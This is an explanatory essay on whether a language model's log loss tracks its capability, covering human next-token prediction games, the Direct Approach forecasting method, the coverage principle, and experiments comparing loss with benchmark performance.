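This matters because researchers often identify a feature (a pattern that the network detects and uses) by reading the passages that activate it and working out what they have in common. That works well for a feature such as "names of cities", but less well for a slight tendency of certain phrases to come before a comma, which nobody has needed to notice. A researcher could easily dismiss such a feature as noise, even if the model's low loss depends on thousands like it. This is a realistic concern, given the finding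 that small models rely on word statistics absent from human guesses.

But a model can outperform people without using unfamiliar concepts. A feature that leads from "Elvis" to "Presley" is easy to understand, even though no one remembers every name on the web. The attention heads that let GPT-2 small copy repeated text recall it far better than people can, and Vaidya and colleagues could still explain what those heads do. If models are ahead mostly because they remember more ordinary facts and phrases, they may have too many features for anyone to list, but each one could be easy to recognize.

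It's also unclear where GPT-2 belongs on Olah's curve, because it is past human level at predicting tokens but far below it at writing a coherent page. The token games would show that interpretation is about to get harder only if the curve measured capability by prediction in particular. Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-2's internal representations of words in context helped explain brain activity better than fixed representations of the same words, which suggests that the model has something in common with people. They caution, though, that the brain and the model need not carry out the shared computations in the same way.

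## How a more capable predictor can have a higher loss

The usual explanation for the human results is that log loss gives little weight to the tokens on which people do well. A participant in the comments on *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* used this argument against a reader who thought that people must have a low perplexity, since they write and do mathematics better than GPT-3. In general form, it has four premises:

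1. Log loss is an average over all tokens, and every token counts the same.
2. Most tokens depend on surface statistics, including which of several equivalent wordings an author happened to prefer.
3. Few tokens depend on solving the problem in the text, such as working out what somebody is trying to say.
4. Success at a task depends heavily on those few tokens.

If all four are true, one predictor can be more capable than another and still have a higher loss. The commenter expected that no circuit in the human brain has a lower perplexity than GPT-3.

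### A worked example

To see how large the effect could be, sort the tokens of a text into classes. If w is the share of tokens in a class and d is a predictor's average reducible loss on them, then

reducible loss = Σ w × d

with the sum running over the classes. The table gives invented figures for a person who matches the ideal predictor wherever the text calls for reasoning, and a model that matches it everywhere else.

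| Class of token | Share of text | Person's reducible loss | Model's reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs reasoning | 1% | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Everything else | 99% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Average | | 0.99 bits | 0.02 bits |

The person's perplexity is almost twice the ideal predictor's, while the model's is 1.4% above it. The model would have to be 99 bits worse than the ideal predictor on every reasoning token to match the person's perplexity.

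Suppose the person and the model each write a page of 1,000 tokens, ten of which need reasoning. If only one token is right at each of these ten points, the model's 2-bit loss means that it gives the right token a probability of 1/4, so it gets all ten right about once in a million pages, while the person gets them right every time. The person's extra bit of loss on the other 990 tokens doesn't make their writing worse, because it measures how badly they predict other authors' wording, and they can use their own when they write.

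### Testing the premises

Log loss weights all tokens equally, but a class that makes up a small share of the tokens can account for a large share of the reducible loss, meaning the bits that a predictor could still save. In the table, reasoning tokens are 1% of the text but account for all of the model's reducible loss.

Some evidence suggests that most tokens depend on surface statistics. Small models' predictions closely follow counts of word sequences, as Jacobs and Grobol found, but people's guesses hardly do. One player of Redwood's guessing game listed near misses in the comments, such as typing "deserved" where the author had written "earned", and "drive" for "dedication". The player had apparently understood the sentences and missed only the wording. But nobody seems to have sorted the tokens of ordinary web text into these two classes, and many tokens belong to neither because they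 depend on facts.

The classes also overlap. In "The kettle was boiling, so she switched it off", a predictor that knows only common phrases might give "off" a probability of 1/2, with most of the rest on "on". A predictor that understands the situation gives "off" a probability of nearly 1, which lowers its loss by about one bit. If reductions like this are common, understanding lowers the loss slightly on many tokens, and the 1% in the table is misleading.

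It is harder than it looks to show that few tokens need reasoning. *Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks* gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People see the next word as the important one, but the loss gives it no more weight than "rainy" or "capital". This shows that some tokens matter more to people, but not that those tokens need more reasoning, because a model can memorize that Nairobi is in Kenya. The post also draws a different conclusion from the equal weighting. GPT-4 rivals people on the tokens they care about even though its training never singled those tokens out, so benchmarks built around human interests may underrate it. The weighted sum doesn't determine which weights are right.

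*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes most tokens as nearly certain given the text before them, with only a few "pivotal" ones that could go several ways. For a simplified kind of language model, it shows that the difficulty of learning depends more on the amount of this variation than on the length of the text. This doesn't confirm that few tokens matter, because pivotal tokens aren't necessarily the ones that require reasoning. For example, choosing between "couch" and "sofa" is pivotal but takes no thought. The last digit of a long multiplication takes a lot of work to predict, but it isn't pivotal because an ideal predictor is certain of it.

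The premise that success depends on a few tokens is most plausible for exams, where a single token may hold the answer. It is less clear for code, where a missing bracket is an error of surface form but can stop a program from running, and for prose, where GPT-2 drifts off its subject gradually rather than at a particular token. Experiments that intervene on selected tokens can test this premise more directly than the human results can.

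### Infinite loss and unlimited ability

Ivanov's model that never outputs the letter Z is the extreme case. A single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite, however long the text is. But few readers would mind if a writer avoided the letter, for example by calling a zebra a striped horse.

The same thing can happen with a finite loss. Suppose that semicolons make up 0.2% of tokens, and that a good predictor gives them a probability of 2^−5 where they occur. A writer who dislikes semicolons gives them 2^−30. Each semicolon then adds an extra 25 bits to the writer's loss, which averages 0.002 × 25 = 0.05 bits per token. The probability withheld from semicolons goes to other tokens, which lowers the loss by about 0.003 bits per token. The net increase of about 0.047 bits is more than twice the 0.02 bits that the model in the table lost by failing at reasoning.

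A little training would fix most of this. If the writer's predictions gave 1% weight to the ideal predictor's probabilities, the writer's loss on any token could exceed the ideal predictor's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The semicolon penalty would drop to about 0.01 bits. Models train on log loss for billions of tokens, so they are unlikely to have such habits by accident, whereas nobody has trained people out of them. But a developer could add one on purpose. Ivanov raises this possibility about proposals to slow AI development by capping how well models may predict, because a trick less obvious than the missing Z might raise a capable model's perplexity.

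### Predicting other people's words and writing your own

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) measures how badly a predictor q does on text that people wrote. Swapping the two distributions gives a different quantity:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) × log₂ (q(x) ÷ p(x))

This is an average over what the predictor itself would write, and it's large when the predictor writes things that people hardly ever would.

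In the earlier example, the true probabilities after "The kettle is" were 1/2 for "boiling", 1/4 for "on" and 1/4 for "empty". A single-minded writer always writes "boiling". A rambler gives 90% of the probability to those three words, in the right proportions, and 10% to words like "purple", whose combined true probability is about one in a million.

| Predictor | D(p ‖ q), on people's text | D(q ‖ p), on its own text |
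|---|---|---|
| Single-minded writer | infinite | 1 bit |
| Rambler | 0.15 bits | 1.5 bits |

The rambler predicts very well, but one word in ten that it writes is nonsense. The single-minded writer's text is sensible throughout, and the 1 bit reflects only its lack of variety. Programs that generate text often discard a model's least likely tokens. This would remove all of the rambler's nonsense, but it wouldn't help a model that has lost track of an argument.

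Ordinary pretraining lowers D(p ‖ q), because the training text is a sample of what people write. Nobody can calculate D(q ‖ p) without knowing p, but a reader who judges whether a model's output is sensible is judging something close to it. The 2022 post suggests that next-token prediction is probably much less efficient per bit of training data than other tasks at producing a useful model. It is still the best pretraining task because text is so cheap.

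### Barnett and Shah on whole texts

Matthew Barnett, who had proposed judging models by whether readers can tell their texts from real ones, argued in the same comments that people are better than models at whole texts even if they are worse at single tokens. Barnett pointed out that a language model is formally a probability distribution over whole texts, and that predicting one token at a time is just a convenient way to build it. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that being better at single tokens would make models better at whole texts too, because the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Shah regarded writing a novel as a separate task, as different from language modelling as composing music is from playing it.

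Barnett then imagined an expert and a model each writing an article. The true distribution is the distribution of articles people write, so the expert's article should be fairly probable under it. The model's article will probably contain some incoherence that no person would produce, which makes it extremely improbable. Barnett argued that next-token scores don't reveal this, because a predictor can get most tokens right without understanding much of the article as a whole. Using another model to estimate the probabilities wouldn't reveal it either, since that model would have the same weakness.

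This argument is about D(q ‖ p), while Shah was talking about D(p ‖ q). Barnett had defined the better model as the one with the lower cross-entropy on the true distribution, which is Shah's measure, so the conclusion doesn't follow under that definition. Barnett conceded that a person's cross-entropy would probably be very high, because some kinds of text would never occur to them, but thought this was no worse than a model giving near-zero probability to almost any real text. But two near-zero probabilities can be very unequal. On a text of 1,000 tokens, a loss of 4 bits per token gives a probability of 2^−4,000, and a loss of 5 bits gives 2^−5,000, which is 2^1,000 times smaller.

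Barnett also suggested limiting the true distribution to the texts we care about, perhaps even to articles by Shah. Shah objected that if the task is to reproduce whatever a certain person writes, then by definition no machine can do better than that person. Shah also expected to fail Barnett's test if the judge could learn over time, because the judge would come to recognize Shah's habits.

Shah would test people fairly by comparing a text a person writes with one drawn from the dataset, and counting how often the two are identical. They almost never would be, so the test has to be limited to continuations of a given opening, and then to a single token, which makes it similar to Redwood's experiments.

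Shah describes the measure correctly, but it means less for people than for models. A model writes with the same probabilities it predicts with, but people don't write by drawing words from the percentages they would enter on a website. In the paired-comparison game, players could not give even the most absurd token less than 1% against the true one. Text drawn from those answers would be gibberish, unlike anything the players write.

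### The Direct Approach

Barnett went on to use the reader test for forecasting. An earlier forecast, from 2021, had extended the trend in models' perplexity until it reached an estimate of human-level perplexity. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett explains what was wrong with this by means of a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many models:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

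Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were unlimited, and in theory it equals the entropy of the text. A model would need infinite computation to reach E, which Barnett had in effect treated as the human level. Human-level performance must therefore come at a loss above E, and the problem is to estimate how far above.

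Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, argue that indistinguishability implies competence. If no judge can tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model can't be making mistakes that scientists don't make. They define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples a judge needs to tell its output from the real thing. If a judge needed 250 moves on average to tell a chess model from a grandmaster, the model would have to play about as well as the grandmaster, since most games end sooner.

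An ideal judge, who knows both distributions, gains D bits of evidence per token on average, where D is now the divergence between them. Starting from even odds and stopping at 90% confidence takes about 2.5 bits, so

tokens needed ≈ s × 2.5 ÷ D

where s is a slowdown factor, the number of times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. For the model in the first table, with a reducible loss of 0.02 bits, an ideal judge would need about 127 tokens. A human judge who is 50 times slower would need about 6,300.

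A competent reader would surely notice the model's errors well before 6,300 tokens, by which point it would have faced about 63 reasoning tokens and gotten most of them wrong. People notice failures of reasoning faster than an odd frequency of commas, so a single slowdown factor can't apply to both. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the factor and test whether it is constant. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it.

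The direction of the divergence also matters, because the judge gains evidence from the model's text at a rate of D(q ‖ p), while a scaling law for loss gives only D(p ‖ q). For the rambler, the two differ by a factor of ten.

The inputs were mostly guesses. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged estimates from the staff of Epoch AI, the research group behind the method. For the slowdown factor, the middle 70% of the resulting distribution ran from about 10 to 289. For the k-performance needed for transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did), it ran from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* notes that the forecast date is sensitive to both.

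Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined the method with trends in computing, investment and algorithms, and gave transformative AI a high chance of arriving by 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median date of 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs for these trends, 2052 with inputs from experts in a forecasting tournament, and 2065 with inputs from the tournament's superforecasters. Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting. One reader of his post raised the weighting argument, worrying that a developer who had run out of scientific papers could keep lowering the average loss by training on other text without gaining any scientific ability.

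People's poor perplexity is no objection to the Direct Approach, which holds that a low enough loss would guarantee competence, but not that competence requires a low loss. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of Go, where a program can be very strong and play nothing like a human. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) likewise treats writing software indistinguishable from an expert's as sufficient but not necessary proof of programming ability. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the computation needed, and useful models could arrive much earlier.

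### The coverage principle

Chen and colleagues look for a quantity that predicts a model's success better than the loss does when the model gets several attempts at a problem. In Best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best one. Earlier studies had found that success at Best-of-N sampling indicates how well a model will do after reinforcement learning.

If y is a complete answer drawn from the distribution p of good answers, and q is the model's distribution, Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile as

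Cov_N = the probability that p(y) ÷ q(y) ≥ N

The coverage profile is the share of answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability they should have, so N attempts will probably miss them. Despite the name, a low value is good. If p(y) is the probability an answer should have and q(y) is the probability the model gives it, the reducible loss on whole answers is the average of log₂ (p(y) ÷ q(y)), and the coverage profile is the share of answers for which this logarithm is at least log₂ N. A model can have a high loss even when its coverage profile is low, and the reverse is also possible.

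Two hypothetical models predict the answers to a set of problems with one correct answer each. The even model gives every correct answer a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits. The patchy model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on 90% of the problems and 2^−30 on the others, for an average loss of 3 bits.

| Attempts per problem | Even model solves | Patchy model solves |
|---|---|---|
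| 1 | 6% | 90% |
| 36 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 90% |

The patchy model has the lower loss and does much better on a single attempt, but the even model does better with 100 attempts. The coverage profile at N = 100, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, at 0 for the even model and 10% for the patchy one. The even model is also a better starting point for post-training, which can reward a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one.

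A low loss guarantees some coverage, but Chen and colleagues show that the guarantee is weak. The model in the first table loses an average of 0.02 bits per token, or 20 bits per 1,000-token page. By their formula, guaranteeing that Best-of-N misses no more than a tenth of the pages takes about 10^60 attempts. A few million would be enough if the model lost 20 bits on every page, but it could have the same average by losing 200 bits on a tenth of the pages and none on the rest.

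A model with good coverage can also have an infinite loss. Suppose that an event happens once in a thousand cases and a model learns from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples contains the event, in which case the model that best fits the data gives the event a probability of zero. That model's expected loss is infinite, although it covers 999 cases in a thousand.

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* explains why next-token training works well anyway. Each training example to which a model gives a probability N times too low adds log N to its total loss, so the best-fitting model can't have many such examples. Coverage therefore improves faster than the loss as the training data grow, and its improvement doesn't depend on the length of the answers as the loss's does. On this account, log loss is a good training objective even where it's a poor measure of the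 trained model.

Chen and colleagues tested this on models trained for a reasoning task on graphs (networks of points and links), where they knew p exactly. The reducible loss kept falling during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success about as well as loss did with few attempts, and better with many. The final loss rose in proportion to problem length, but coverage did not change.

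Nobody knows p for ordinary text, so nobody can calculate the coverage profile on it. An artificial task provides only limited evidence about web-trained models. Coverage also depends on whose answers the model has to cover. If semicolons occur at random, about 86% of 1,000-token pages contain at least one, and the writer who avoids semicolons gives each of those pages a probability over a million times too low. This writer covers other people's pages very poorly but might still solve every task. Coverage avoids the weighting problem only when p is limited to answers that solve the task, in any style the model might use. Chen and colleagues connect coverage of the data to success on the task by assuming that the training data contain enough good answers. If a tenth of the data's answers are correct, for example, a small failure to cover the data can become a failure up to ten times as large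 on the task.

### How much the human results can prove

Let a be the person's reducible loss on ordinary tokens, b the model's on reasoning tokens, and w the share of tokens that need reasoning. If each is otherwise ideal, the person has the higher loss whenever

(1 − w) × a > w × b

With a = 1 and b = 2, as in the first table, this is true for any w below one third. At w = 30%, the person still has the higher loss, at 0.7 bits to the model's 0.6. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how many tokens need reasoning from who has the higher loss. The human results show that log loss doesn't rank different kinds of predictor by capability, but only evidence from models can show that competence accounts for a small part of a model's loss.

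The human results also provide little evidence about how similar models compare. The first model was 2 bits worse than ideal on the reasoning tokens, which gave it a loss of 0.02 bits. If another model is only 1 bit worse on those tokens, its loss is 0.01 bits. The difference is tiny, but it comes entirely from reasoning, so the model that reasons better has the lower loss. Real models aren't ideal on ordinary tokens, but those trained in similar ways may have learned much the same surface statistics, so they could differ mainly on the harder tokens. Pachocki goes further, saying that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. The human results are compatible with that view.

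### Do people know more than they can report?

All of this assumes that people predict ordinary tokens worse. The reader who compared the game to connecting GPT-3 to a robot rejected that assumption. This reader argued that the brain learns mainly by predicting what it will sense next, as language models learn by predicting text, and that because people are better than GPT-3 at writing and mathematics, the language areas of the brain must predict text at least as well. Another commenter agreed that the brain predicts text but saw no reason to think that it does so better than GPT-3, since people may have learned mathematics without becoming extremely good at predicting the internet.

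The two commenters disagree about whether people absorb surface statistics that they don't need. The robot commenter argues that the brain has an enormous capacity to learn, receives far more sensory information than reward, and can't tell in advance which details will matter, so it learns to predict everything. The commenter who made the weighting argument expects human learning to favor what is worth knowing, even at a low level.

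If the brain unconsciously predicts as well as GPT-3, people are no longer an example of high capability with high loss. The worked examples would still show that a predictor can have both, but we would not have found one. Another participant replied that a skill doesn't matter if nobody can use it. That is reasonable for deciding who wins the game, but not for deciding whether loss measures capability.

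A 2026 reanalysis by Inés Schönmann and colleagues, which Antonello describes in *Language Models*, casts doubt on the seemingly direct evidence of hidden prediction from Goldstein and colleagues' podcast study. In that study, brain recordings carried information about a word before the speaker said it. The reanalysis replaced the brain with two systems that can't predict anything, one representing only the current word and the other only the sound of the speech. Both also appeared to carry information about the next word, because neighbouring words depend on each other. Any system that registers "what's in a" contains a hint of "name", whether or not it predicts that word. Standard corrections for this dependence didn't remove the effect.

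These signals therefore aren't good evidence that the brain makes predictions, though, as Antonello's account makes clear, the reanalysis doesn't show that it makes none. Reading times remain the better evidence for hidden knowledge. They suggest that people know some statistics that their guesses don't reveal, but fewer names and rare words than large models do.

Even the guessing game, which required no probabilities, may have missed some of what players knew. The player who typed "deserved" may have half expected "earned" as well, but the game had no way to record that.

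The commenters proposed several tests. People could practice for days while researchers record how much each doubling of practice helps. Fast and lasting improvement would suggest that players were learning to express knowledge they already had, though the seven players who made over 500 guesses showed no sign of such improvement. Researchers could also train a model to play the same game by seeing the screen and moving the mouse, then compare its learning curve with people's. Or people could read an unpublished story and, for each sentence or paragraph, pick the true continuation from a list where the others are machine-written. This is closer to what people have practice at, but a reader could pass by recognizing machine prose without predicting the story.

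## Controlled experiments that separate loss from ability

Researchers have more control when they compare models with each other than with people. They can train several models on the same text and compare test scores at equal loss, or replace a few of the tokens a model writes and count how many answers it still gets right.

### Equal loss, equal scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found almost no large differences in ability between models with the same log loss. Such differences could appear if log loss measured little besides surface statistics. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and network design. They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks in the two languages, from trivia and reading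 comprehension to exams and arithmetic.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted each copy's test scores against its loss. The points from all three models fell on the same curves. On a trivia test, the correlation between loss and score was −0.99. The points from another 28 models, trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, mostly fell on the same curves. A small model that had trained for a long time therefore scored about as well as a large model that had reached the same loss sooner.

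Results differed on four tests: MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every model scored no better than chance on them until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, after which scores rose steadily as loss fell further. Other researchers had suggested that sudden gains like this come from all-or-nothing scoring, so Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models assigned to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability started rising at the same loss.

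Models could share a curve even if most of the loss doesn't reflect ability, because models that train on the same text may learn much the same things in the same order. The loss would then show how far a model has got, even if only a few of the things it has learned matter for the test. The threshold fits this explanation, because the loss fell a long way before exam scores changed at all. But scores on the other eight tests improved from the start, so the early reductions in loss didn't come only from better predictions of wording and punctuation.

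More recent work by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) supports the finding, which they call the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They compared two designs of small transformer, with 4 to 134 million parameters, that differ in where they put the normalization layers (which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range). On simple tests such as grade-school science questions, accuracy followed the same trend with loss in both designs. They say the correspondence holds across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer, but not when the training data change. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise finds that the choice of pretraining data is the main influence on how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another.

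People do not meet this condition because they learn language from conversation, school and a small amount of reading, which is about as different from a model's training data as possible. The correspondence between loss and ability therefore gives no reason to expect a person and a model of equal ability to have equal loss.

Future scores can be hard to predict even when models with equal loss score equally. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. In Du and colleagues' experiment, models of every size followed the same curve on MMLU, but extending the flat part of that curve would not have predicted the rise.

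### Exceptions on the same data

In some recent experiments, differences in training loss did not match differences in test performance, even though the models were trained on the same data. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares the usual network design with a new one, Keel. At one learning rate, the usual design had a slightly lower training loss, but Keel did better on tests. The paper also reports a mismatch between a model with 64 wide layers and one with 256 narrow layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. These results contradict the claim that architecture makes no difference to how loss relates to ability, though only for small gaps in loss.

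*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models in five groups. Within each group, the models had the same design, size and amount of training data, and differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step of training. Models with a lower loss tended to do better on later tasks, but in three of the groups, some did worse than models with a higher loss. So the weight decay that gives the lowest loss is not always the best choice for the finished model.

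At 150 million parameters, differences between test scores can be mostly noise. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight models of this size, seven of which trained on artificially varied text. All seven scored better than the eighth, but the models' ranking by loss didn't exactly match their ranking by accuracy. The researchers had already dropped five of their ten tests because models this small showed no meaningful differences on them.

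The clearest case of test scores getting worse as loss fell came late in training. Developers often finish pretraining with a second stage on different data. For the model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), test scores rose throughout the first stage as the loss fell. The developers then tried three versions of the second stage. Each had a lower final training loss than the one before, and worse test scores. They suspect that the second-stage data didn't resemble the tests closely enough for better prediction of that data to improve the scores.

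### Same predictions, different representations

The best-known evidence against relying on loss comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), in which Liu, Xie and colleagues deliberately produced models with nearly identical loss but different abilities. The models had 2 million to 730 million parameters and filled in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than predicting the next token. The training text came from artificial sources, such as a randomly generated grammar, so the researchers could calculate the true probabilities and therefore the lowest possible loss.

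To measure ability, they froze each trained network and fitted a simple classifier to its internal representations. The classifier had to identify hidden features of a sentence, such as which grammatical symbol had produced part of it. The table compares three predictors on the grammar text, where the lowest possible loss was 3.196.

| Predictor | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
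| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the representations | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The perfect predictor did worst because it was only a table of correct probabilities, which gave the classifier less useful information than the inside of a trained network. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the text, and accuracy kept improving after the loss had stopped falling.

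Liu and colleagues use an invented language of brackets to explain how models with the same loss can differ in ability. Every sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model has to restore one that is hidden. One network might count both kinds and restore the kind with fewer. Another might combine many random features that happen to give the right answer for every sentence in the language. Both have the lowest possible loss, but only the counting network can tell how unbalanced an arbitrary string of brackets is. Liu and colleagues prove that the counting solution is "flatter", meaning that small changes to the parameters affect its loss less, and that ordinary training tends to move towards flatter solutions once the loss is as low as it can go.

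The experiment is weaker evidence for the surface-statistics explanation than it looks. If two models assign the same probability as each other to every token, they will write the same text, so neither can be better at writing a page or answering a question. They differ only in how useful their internal representations are for further training. The surface-statistics explanation is instead about which of a model's predictions its ability depends on.

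Du and colleagues also argue that the result applies only to models near the lowest possible loss, while large language models are far from it. Their own models answered prompts without further training, so the two studies measured different kinds of ability. The 2022 result is still a warning for developers, because they train base models much further. The weight-decay experiments suggest that the concern also applies to ordinary text.

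### Worse predictions after post-training

Chat models can have higher loss than their base models despite greater ability. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward. On nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and news stories, the RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models. They were worse even at predicting conversations with chat assistants, which are close to what they had been trained to produce.

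Li and colleagues trained base and RLHF models further on the kinds of text used in the test, and the RLHF models still predicted it less well. If post-training had only distorted the final probabilities and left the underlying knowledge intact, a little further training should have closed the gap. The RLHF models also did poorly in a version of Shannon's guessing game, which doesn't depend on calibration, so poor calibration can't be the whole explanation.

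The RLHF models were very good at predicting their own text. They gave their top candidate an average probability of nearly 0.9, while base models gave theirs less than 0.7. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that, on average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of the 100 RLHF answers. When asked to compare Python with JavaScript, one model repeated the same phrases in the same order across its answers, with varied text in between. Li and colleagues interpret these phrases as an implicit plan. Having a rough plan helps a model keep a long answer coherent, but a model predicting other people's text has to stay uncertain about what comes next.

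The RLHF models resemble the invented single-minded writer, who writes sensible text but predicts other people's text badly. They are also the closest parallel among models to the human results. But every RLHF model in the study began as a good predictor, and probably owed most of its ability to that. The comparison shows that a model can keep or improve its ability while its loss rises, but not that a model could have become capable without first reaching a low loss. Li and colleagues also assumed that RLHF models were more capable, and did not measure how much ability the models gained relative to the increase in loss.

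### Tokens that depend on distant text

A low average loss can also hide a specific weakness. Developers used to judge how well models handled long documents by measuring perplexity on them, but models with similar perplexity differed greatly on tasks that require information from many pages earlier. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem to averaging loss over all tokens.

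In the first test, the model had to find a number in a long list. Most of the answer only repeated the question, which any model can predict. As the list grew longer, the loss on the number itself closely tracked accuracy, while the loss on the rest of the answer barely did.

Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues used a strong model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. For each token x, they compared the probability the model gave it with the full document available and with only the last 4,096 tokens:

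gain(x) = ln P(x, full document) − ln P(x, last 4,096 tokens)

A token counts as "key" if its gain is above 2 and the model gives it a log probability above −2 when it has the full document. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full document. The study then measured other models' perplexity on the key tokens of 50 US government reports and compared the results with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Better models should have lower perplexity and higher benchmark scores, so a useful perplexity measure has a correlation near −1 with those scores.

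| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| All tokens, weighted by gain | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied nearly the same definition of key tokens to 10,000 sequences from the same collection of reports, and only 1.42% of the tokens qualified. A model identical to the reference model except that it could see only the last 4,096 tokens would have a loss at least 2 nats higher on each key token. This could raise its average loss by as little as 0.028 nats, which would increase its perplexity by about 3%. Differences in training data could easily hide a gap that small, even though the model would fail any task that required it to look further back.

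This is the best direct evidence that a few lightly weighted tokens can carry an ability. Fang and colleagues also tested the idea by training models with more weight on tokens that benefit from distant text. After 200 steps on books, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% after ordinary training. The benefit varied a lot, and training on scientific papers gave scores of 16% with the weighting and 14% without it. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) reports an independent comparison on a newer Llama model. The weighted method raised its score on a version of LongBench from 25.5 to 32.9 in 200 steps, while a standard alternative reached 29.1. The paper also claims that the weighted method gained 13 points per billion tokens and the alternative 0.3, but its table implies a ratio of about two to one.

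However, Fang and colleagues measured a narrow ability. They chose tokens that depend on distant text and compared them with tasks that also depend on distant text, so a strong correlation is less surprising than it would be for general ability. On short texts, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) points out, ordinary perplexity tracks task performance well. The key-token method can do worse on such texts. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used it to compare ways of writing out short solutions, its rank correlation was about 0.6, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) adds that the method's results become unstable on texts with fewer than ten key tokens.

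### Reinforcement learning on a fifth of the tokens

A different group of tokens matters when models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the successful solutions more likely. Normally every token contributes to training. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used only the fifth of tokens where the model was least certain what to write.

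Uncertainty here means the entropy of the model's predicted distribution over the next token. Of about a million tokens of reasoning by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, half had an entropy below 0.01 nats and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. Word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest entropy on average, while words like "however", "suppose" and "wait" had the highest. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain positions forks because the reasoning can go in different directions from there.

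Three Qwen3 base models were each trained on mathematics problems twice, once with all the tokens and once with only the top fifth. The table gives their accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and their average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top fifth | Six tests, all tokens | Six tests, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
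| 8 billion parameters | 33.3% | 34.6% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 14 billion | 45.2% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| 32 billion | 55.8% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the smallest model on the other four fifths of the tokens gave much worse results than training it on all of them. The largest gain on AIME 2024 was slightly more than two of its 30 problems, and the models trained on forks also wrote longer solutions, which may account for some of the improvement. Wang and colleagues found their results with a Llama model less convincing because it scored poorly with either method.

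*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by another team at Alibaba, tested the importance of individual tokens more directly. It compared a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters to two versions trained with reinforcement learning, one using SimpleRL and the other using DAPO, the method Wang and colleagues also used. In solutions written by the trained versions, training had left the base model's predictions almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

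The researchers then let the base model write solutions but had the trained model choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. They also did the reverse, letting the trained model write and handing the disputed tokens to the base model. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Main writer | Model choosing the disputed tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
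| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | from 8% to over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5% | from 26% to about 8% |
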